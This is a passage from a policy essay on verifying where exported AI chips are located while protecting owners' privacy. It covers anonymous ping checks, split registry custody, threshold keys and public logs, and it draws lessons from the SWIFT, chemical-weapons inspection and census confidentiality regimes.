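| Owner | Which of its chips answered, and when | Anything about other owners' chips |
| Chipmaker | Which chips it enrolled, and for whom | Which chips answered |
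| Landmark servers | A network address, the time and a distance limit | Which chip answered |
| Relay | The operator's network address and the time | The content of the answer |
| Verifier | How many chips in each buyer's group answered "yes" | Which chips they were, and where |
| Registry | Serial numbers and buyers | The weekly answers |
| BIS | The weekly totals | Sites, movements and workloads |

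The landmark servers are the weakest point for privacy. A timed message has to take a direct route, so the operator can't hide its address behind a relay. A landmark company whose server handled 2,000 exchanges from one address could estimate the size of the site. Operators could make that estimate less accurate by spreading the exchanges over several landmark companies or by adding dummy exchanges. The weekly answers would still be private unless a landmark company and the verifier compared their records, and the random delay would make that comparison less precise.

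### When 50 chips don't answer

One week the verifier counts 9,950 answers. One buyer's group is 48 short and two others are short by one each. Ordinary failures help put this in proportion. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. For 10,000 chips that is

10,000 × 0.0045 ≈ 45 a year,

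or slightly less than one a week. Fifty in a single week is therefore far too many for random failures, even at the much higher rate of 9% a year that Meta's training run would imply, which comes to about 17 a week. But 48 chips fill exactly six servers, so one broken network switch or a weekend of maintenance could explain most of the gap.

The verifier should first tell the three buyers their totals and give them two weeks. Each buyer knows which of its own servers didn't answer. If the six servers start answering again, nobody outside the buyer needs to learn anything more. If the chips have failed permanently, the buyer sends the serial numbers and repair papers for the 48 chips, and the registry removes them from the group.

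If the buyer can't explain the gap, BIS has to find out which chips are missing, and the anonymous answers don't show that. Some group-signature schemes let an authority identify a signer, but a chip that doesn't respond leaves no signature to trace. The verifier would have to request serial numbers from all 2,000 chips in the group and find the missing 48 by elimination, so the other 1,952 would lose their anonymity for that check. The alternative is to send an inspector.

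The rules could allow the system to reveal identities in three cases:

- a group stays short by more than a published number after two weeks, and its owner can't account for the gap;
- the owner asks, for example because somebody has stolen its chips;
- somebody has extracted a chip's secret, so the verifier has to block that chip.

A roll call should cover only the affected group. Once it is finished, the verifier should delete the serial numbers of the chips that responded. It is equally important that the party that wants the data is not the one that can order a roll call.

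### What anonymity costs

With permanent identifiers, BIS would have the 50 serial numbers on the first day and could look up the buyers. In the protocol above, each buyer has its own group, so BIS would learn the buyers' names almost as quickly, but it might wait two weeks or more for the serial numbers. If all 10,000 chips belonged to one group, BIS would know only that 50 were missing, and five companies would come under suspicion. Smaller groups make tracing easier but weaken anonymity. A group for each buyer seems a sensible compromise, since BIS already knows how many chips it licensed to each.

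If a buyer resells 100 chips to another company, the chips stay in the first buyer's group until somebody enrols them again. If they later go missing, investigators would have to trace sales records from the first buyer to the last. CSET wants a single body to know each chip's intended location even after it has changed hands several times, which isn't possible with a system built only on anonymous counts.

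A slow loss of chips is also harder to detect from a total. One missing chip a week looks much like normal wear, so the verifier would need to compare the totals with repair records every few months. Codes that change every week would also give owners little help in finding stolen chips.

For most commercial neoclouds, an identifier with a yes-or-no answer is probably the better choice. It avoids collecting location history and telemetry, which do the most damage if they leak, and lets BIS act quickly on a missing chip. Anonymous answers make more sense where the owner doesn't trust the verifier's government, or where the pattern of replies from individual chips would be sensitive.

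### Coarse regions, short retention and public code

A regulator can collect less information without new cryptography by making the permitted region as large as the licence allows. Reporting that a chip is "outside the restricted countries" reveals less than reporting that it is "in Malaysia", but BIS licenses some exports country by country, and the broader report would miss an unapproved move from Malaysia to Indonesia. Even a large region protects an owner only if it contains several sites where the chip could be.

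Deleting old records limits how much a thief could take. Weekly checks of 10,000 chips produce 520,000 individual records a year. If the verifier deletes each record after four weeks, a thief could take at most about 40,000, and the verifier would permanently keep only 260 totals a year, one per buyer per week. The rules would have to say that these totals satisfy the usual five-year duty to keep export records, because otherwise cautious companies would keep every individual record.

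Someone has to audit the verifier's machines to check that it deletes data, because public code on the owner's side can't show this. Anonymous signatures help because the verifier never receives a serial number that it could keep.

### Sites that cannot connect

Avellar and Grunewald describe several substitutes for pings at data centres with no outside connection. An inspector can visit and check serial numbers against the records. Staff can instead walk through the building with a camera while an auditor tells them which rack to open. BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

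Each method can reveal less if the inspector checks a sample. If a share *m* of the chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips are missing, checking a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of revealing it. Having the same chance of detecting a loss of 0.5%, or 50 chips in 10,000, takes a sample of about 600. An inspector with a scanner could check that many, but it would be unreasonable to require them to be mailed in.

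Video is cheaper than an in-person visit but still shows the inside of the building. Returning chips avoids showing the building, but a defence ministry may refuse to hand working hardware to a foreign embassy. Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as invasive and ping checks as non-invasive.

An inspector could narrow that gap by bringing a portable landmark server into the building. The chips would respond to it over a local cable, and the inspector would record only the total, not a list of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar step, confirming serial-number checks with a cryptographic attestation from a running chip.

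### What exists and what is still on paper

| Design or component | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Full telemetry with identifiers | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs through Fleet Intelligence |
| Ping check with an identifier | Rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100; Nvidia's own location check also uses communication delays |
| Identifier with only a yes-or-no answer | No public product, though a verifier could delete the distances from an existing ping check |
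| Limited-purpose key in a GPU | On paper |
| Direct anonymous attestation | Built into TPMs and many older Intel chips, but not known to be in any AI chip |
| Zero-knowledge proofs that a position lies in an area | Research prototypes on phones and PCs |
| Chip that finds its own position and attests only "allowed" | On paper |
| Private position proofs that resist colluding devices | Theory, and they need quantum communication |

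A server's TPM may already support DAA, but it identifies the server rather than the GPUs, which somebody could move to another machine, so each GPU would need its own anonymous credential. Chips already in use might receive one through a firmware update if their security processors can do the arithmetic. Nvidia has not said whether they can.

Avellar and Grunewald think ordinary ping checks could be ready in about a year. New hardware would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to two years to develop a secure processor that attests to a chip's location, and another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips.

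CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on any. During that period, a neocloud could ask Nvidia for a version of Fleet Intelligence that sent only an identifier and a yes-or-no answer. Nvidia already has the parts to build this, and no published rule requires it to collect more.

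## Who should hold the registry, and what would bind them?

No single body could hold the registry and satisfy both BIS and a wary foreign customer. It is probably best to split the registry, so that BIS knows who bought each chip and an independent body outside the United States holds the results of the location checks. A law would also have to limit what each could do with its records, and current US texts contain few such limits. Collecting less data would make the choice of who holds the registry less dangerous, but someone would still have to hold a list of serial numbers and buyers, because even an anonymous weekly check needs one to follow up missing chips.

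### Five possible custodians

Avellar and Grunewald write that BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS could verify where exported chips are. The customer's government or an international body could also do it.

| Custodian | Whom it must obey | What it could gain from misuse | Could foreign buyers trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | US law and its shareholders | Knowledge of customers' fleets and plans | Not if they bargain with it over price and supply |
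| BIS | The Commerce Secretary and the president | Leverage in disputes with other countries | Not if they fear Washington |
| BIS-certified third party | BIS, its home courts and whoever pays it | Fees, or money from selling data | More than the vendor, depending on where it is based |
| Customer's own government | Its own ministers and courts | Knowledge of local companies, or a way to hide diversion | Usually, where courts are independent |
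| International body | Its member states, under a treaty | Little for itself, though members may want the data | Probably the most, but no such body exists |

Nvidia could start a registry soonest, because it already knows which chips it made and who first bought them. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* presents company control as a safeguard. Company control would limit officials' access to the records, but it would leave them with a company that has commercial reasons to use them.

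BIS has no commercial stake in chip sales, and it answers to Congress. But Avellar and Grunewald describe it as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, which would leave it poorly equipped to guard a sensitive database. The CBO estimate includes ten extra staff, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each, to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO's list of tasks doesn't include running a registry. A foreign ministry that registered its chips with BIS would also be giving a list of them to the US government, which it may one day have to negotiate against.

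Chip owners might disagree about whether their own government should hold the registry. A German hospital would probably be happy for a German agency to hold its records, but a private AI cloud company might prefer Nvidia if its government favours a state-owned rival. The US government would worry that a government profiting from diversion would falsely report every chip as present. Each national registry would also cover only one country, so if a chip left Singapore for Jakarta, the two governments would have to compare their lists before either could be sure what had happened.

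An international body would take the longest to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took more than four years to come into force. US export controls are also aimed mainly at China, so a body open to every state would have to enforce them against one of its own members. A smaller group of countries that sell and buy the chips is more plausible. Avellar and Grunewald expect that methods developed for export controls could later be used to monitor international agreements on AI. A body that served such an agreement would be a more natural custodian of the registry.

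### CSET's third party, and who certifies it

CSET separates knowing where each chip should be from running the servers that check. It wants one entity to be responsible for reporting a chip that is in the wrong place, even after several resales, to make non-compliance harder. That entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under this proposal, Nvidia could keep the list of intended locations as long as another organisation ran the checks.

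Certification addresses the conflict of interest fairly well. If Nvidia ran the servers, it might avoid reporting a large customer for fear of losing sales, and it could study the results before its next negotiation. A company that sells no chips would have no reason to do either.

The registry's custodian may have commercial motives. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* already invites exporters to book a demonstration of the company's checks, so holding the registry could become a profitable business. If exporters choose and pay the custodian, it has a reason to be lenient with them. If BIS pays it for each lead, it has a reason to report too many. A fixed levy on all exporters would weaken both incentives.

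Nobody has yet set up the necessary institutions. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors, and CSIS pointed out that the bill's network of trusted servers didn't exist either. Huizenga's June draft would allow checks through a "trusted landmark server" but doesn't define what makes a server trusted or who may run it.

Certification by BIS offers much less protection to a foreign customer whose main fear is the US government. BIS would set the standard and could withdraw the certificate, which might put the custodian out of business. The custodian would therefore find it hard to refuse an informal BIS request for more data than the rules required.

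BIS might not need to ask informally. The June draft would let Commerce demand information for its registry from anyone involved in the "oversight" of an exported chip, which very probably includes a company that runs location checks. An American custodian would also have to comply with subpoenas and intelligence orders, as Nvidia would.

A custodian based abroad would be less exposed to subpoenas, but it would still depend on BIS for its certificate. Joint certification would be better. BIS could certify that the checks were accurate, and a data-protection authority in the customer's country could certify that the custodian disclosed only what the rules allowed. The custodian could then lose its right to operate if it gave the US government too much information.

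CSIS recommends an independent feasibility review led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before Congress mandates any controls. NIST is well qualified to judge the technology and doesn't prosecute exporters. But like BIS, it is part of the US Commerce Department, so its approval would reassure foreign customers more about the engineering than about American motives.

### Dividing the registry

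Under split custody, one body holds identities and another holds locations, so nobody can link the two without records from both bodies. For example, an identity office could hold each chip's serial number, its buyer and a random code. A location office would hold only the code and the chip's latest location result.

| Identity office | Location office |
|---|---|
| Code 4471: serial number, and a neocloud in Penang as buyer | Code 4471: "outside the restricted countries", 30 November |

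A thief who broke into the identity office would learn who had bought the chips but not where they were, and one who broke into the location office would see codes and answers without names. BIS could run the identity office without learning much new, since it already knows the buyers from its licences. The location office could be abroad.

The separation fails if the location office keeps network addresses or distances, since these can identify a site and its owner. IAPS recommends spreading landmark servers across several providers so that the system still works if attackers control some of them. But in its design, the servers share the chip's address and their distance estimates with one another, so each provider could learn roughly where the chip was.

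Split custody also gives little protection if both offices answer to the same government. Both agencies that held halves of the Clipper chip's keys belonged to the US executive branch. Under the June draft, Commerce could order an American location office to hand over its half. A useful split would need one office outside the United States and a clause forbidding Commerce to combine the records except through an agreed procedure. The draft's clause on countries with data-privacy or data-localisation laws could be a basis for letting a foreign body hold the location records.

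An investigator could find a missing chip's buyer in seconds with a single database, but it might take days with two offices. That delay seems acceptable for a chip that has already failed checks for a week.

### Threshold keys and a public log

The table that links codes to serial numbers is the most sensitive part of a divided registry, because it joins the two halves. The identity office could encrypt it with a threshold key, which is split among several holders and works only if enough of them take part.

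In a simple version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Take the line

*y* = 7 + 4*x*,

so that the key is 7. Three holders receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. The holders of 11 and 19 can work out that the slope is (19 − 11) ÷ 2 = 4 and that the key is 11 − 4 = 7. A holder with only one point can't do this, because lines with any starting height pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and remainders, and let the holders decrypt one record together without ever assembling the whole key.

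The three holders could be BIS, the customer's government and an independent custodian, with any two able to open a record. This would prevent BIS from looking up chips alone and a government protecting smugglers from blocking an investigation alone. The custodian would decide whenever the two governments disagreed. A customer's government that wanted a veto would need a rule requiring all three holders to agree, but then BIS couldn't open records on customers in a country that refused to cooperate. I expect the veto to be the hardest point to negotiate.

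Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance of becoming corrupt. The chance that at least two do is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The 5% is invented, and the protection is weaker if one government can put pressure on two of the holders.

A public log would let outsiders see how often officials used the system. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anybody with an old copy could tell if someone had changed or deleted an entry. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates. A request about one chip might go through as follows:

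1. The location office tells BIS that code 4471 has failed its checks for ten days.
2. A BIS officer asks for the identity behind that code and states the legal ground.
3. The log publishes "Request 212: BIS, failed location checks, one chip" and a fingerprint of the full request, which stays secret for now.
4. The custodian and the customer's government confirm that the request is in the log and within the rules, and each contributes its part of the key.
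5. The officer receives one serial number and the buyer's name.
6. The buyer has 14 days to explain. It produces a repair invoice for a failed GPU, BIS closes the case, and the log records the outcome.

If the officer had asked for every chip belonging to a company in a trade dispute, the other key holders could have refused, and the refusal would have stayed in the log. Publishing entries in weekly batches would make it harder for smugglers to recognise their own case. The log can't reveal a search that bypasses it, so the holders must not use their keys for any request that isn't logged.

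### SWIFT's payment records

SWIFT, the bank messaging service, is a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's approval, to obtain payment records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia and search them for terrorist financing. SWIFT complied in secret until newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. In September 2006, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken Belgian law.

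SWIFT had negotiated some protections. Its representatives could watch the searches and stop them, and the consulting firm Booz Allen audited the programme. Critics doubted Booz Allen's independence because it earned most of its money from the US government. A custodian that depends on BIS for its certificate would face the same doubt.

Europe gained bargaining power at the beginning of 2010, when SWIFT stopped keeping copies in the United States of messages between European banks and Washington needed Europe's cooperation to get them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement that February and approved a revised one in July. The revised agreement limits searches to terrorism, forbids data mining and requires the Treasury to delete unused records within five years. The Treasury must log each search, and overseers, including one the European Commission appoints, can block searches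 as they happen.

Under the agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, has to approve each request for data before it takes effect. When Europol's supervisory body first inspected this work, it found that the written requests were too vague to assess properly, but that Europol had approved them anyway. Europol also receives leads from the programme, which gives it a reason to approve requests. The independent key holder for a chip registry should therefore receive none of the intelligence, and should have to refuse any request that doesn't identify a particular chip.

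In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had also been spying on SWIFT outside the agreement. The European Parliament asked for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission found no evidence that the US had broken it and kept it in force. Whether or not the NSA did this, rules for one agency's requests can't stop another agency from stealing the data.

### Chemical-weapons inspectors

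The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, where its staff can come across trade secrets. An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention says how it must protect them. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and they have access only to the information their work requires. The most intrusive inspections take place when one state accuses another. During these, the host can cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer screens, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

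These rules seem to have protected companies well. The OPCW has inspected thousands of industrial sites, and there is no publicly known case of an inspection leading to a major theft of trade secrets. This is the most encouraging precedent for an international chip custodian, although a registry would hold data on many companies at once, whereas an inspector sees one plant at a time.

Protection has been weaker against spies and insiders. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian agents with hacking equipment in a car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. In 2019, documents leaked from the investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and the OPCW later found that two former inspectors had broken its confidentiality rules. Under the annex, the organisation isn't liable when its staff leak information, whereas a chip owner would want a custodian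 that had to pay compensation for leaks.

The OPCW is not entirely independent of its most powerful members. In April 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to remove its first director-general, José Bustani. An international tribunal ruled the following year that his dismissal was unlawful, but he didn't get the job back. The US government would have less direct control over a treaty body than it has over BIS, but powerful members could still put heavy pressure on it.

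When Congress put the convention into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. It also barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country for testing. Foreign customers who ask for similar limits on chip tracking would be asking for protections the United States demanded for its own companies.

### US census records

Title 13 of the US Code has the strictest written rules of these regimes. Under section 9, the Census Bureau may use the answers of people and businesses only for statistics, may not publish anything that identifies them, and may not show individual answers to anyone but its sworn staff. An employee who leaks answers faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Other agencies can't subpoena the answers.

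A chip registry can't adopt the census law's ban on identifying people, because its purpose is to find the holder of a missing chip. It could adopt that law's protection from subpoenas, which now covers companies' own copies of their census forms. In 1961, the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's copies, because the law protected only those held by the Census Bureau. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the next year. If a law protected only BIS's chip registry, the copies that Nvidia and its customers keep would likewise be open to subpoena.

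The Census Bureau's worst failure came during the Second World War. In 1942, it gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army plan the removal of about 120,000 people from the West Coast to camps. The counts contained no names, so confidentiality law didn't forbid sharing them. That March, Congress also let the Commerce Secretary share individual census records for the war effort. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

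A chip registry would rarely put anyone in such danger. But the census case shows that a legislature can quickly remove a confidentiality rule in an emergency, and that totals without names can still help a government target a group. Publishing chip counts by country would be fairly safe, but counts by town might reveal a military site.

### What the law would have to say

In early December, Congress still had time to add limits. The table compares Huizenga's June draft with stronger limits Congress could write, and shows how a later government could most easily weaken them.

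| Limit | June draft | Stronger version | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | No closed list | Finding diverted chips, and nothing else | A new law, or a broad reading of "diverted" |
| Retention | No limit | Four weeks for passed checks | A new law, but only for records that still exist |
| Notice | None to owners | Notice of each identity lookup, unless a judge delays it | A new law, or routine delays |
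| Appeal against a false alarm | Time to check and repair, but no appeal | A ruling by someone outside BIS within 14 days | A new law, or compliant reviewers |
| Penalties | For breaking export rules | Prison for misusing records, and a right for owners to sue | Pardons or a refusal to prosecute, though owners could still sue |
| Expiry | None | The end of tracking after five years without a new vote | Renewal inside a larger bill |
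| Bar on disablement | No instruction to require a kill switch | A ban on requiring one | A new law, followed by new firmware |

Under the draft, Commerce could write confidentiality duties into its rule and punish a private custodian that ignored them. Breaking any regulation under the Act would count as breaking the Export Control Reform Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. These penalties would do little to deter misuse by Commerce's own officials, who would be enforcing the rule.

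An appeal matters because location checks will sometimes be wrong. IAPS proposes calibrating each landmark server so that about 95% of measured delays fall within the expected limit. If one bad reading were enough to flag a chip, a weekly check of 10,000 honest chips would raise about

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

false alarms. If a chip had to fail three independent checks, the number would fall to 10,000 × 0.05³, or about one. IAPS recommends comparing readings over hours or days for this reason. But the checks wouldn't be fully independent, since an unusual internet route could affect every chip in a building each time.

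A false alarm would most likely harm an honest owner by costing it the next export licence. CBO expects the March text to lead to more licence denials but very few additional penalties. BIS already lets people appeal many of its administrative decisions, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau. A registry note that a chip had failed its checks might not even count as a decision. The owner would need a right to see the note and have it corrected before BIS relied on it.

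The draft's annual reports to Congress on stronger mechanisms would end about five years after enactment, but the tracking would continue. An expiry date on the tracking requirement would force Congress to re-examine the evidence. This would be a modest protection, since lawmakers often renew surveillance powers in must-pass bills.

A ban on disablement should also cover penalties for failed checks. IAPS suggests that chips could eventually slow down or deactivate after failing location verification, once engineers had thoroughly tested the system. The false-alarm figures show how much that could harm honest owners if the testing missed a common fault.

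How long any limit lasts depends partly on who writes it. Nvidia can change its own privacy terms at any time, subject to its contracts. A limit in a BIS rule is only somewhat safer, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual duty to consult the public. The June draft would require consultation on the first tracking rule but doesn't clearly require it for later changes. Removing a limit in a statute takes another act of Congress. An agreement with other governments would make a limit politically harder to drop, though the United States could still withdraw, as either side can from the SWIFT agreement.

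Deletion and foreign key holders would be the hardest protections to reverse. A later government could order the custodian to start keeping every record, but it couldn't recover those already deleted. It could also repeal the rule requiring a second key holder, but it still couldn't open the encrypted table if the other two holders were abroad and refused to help.
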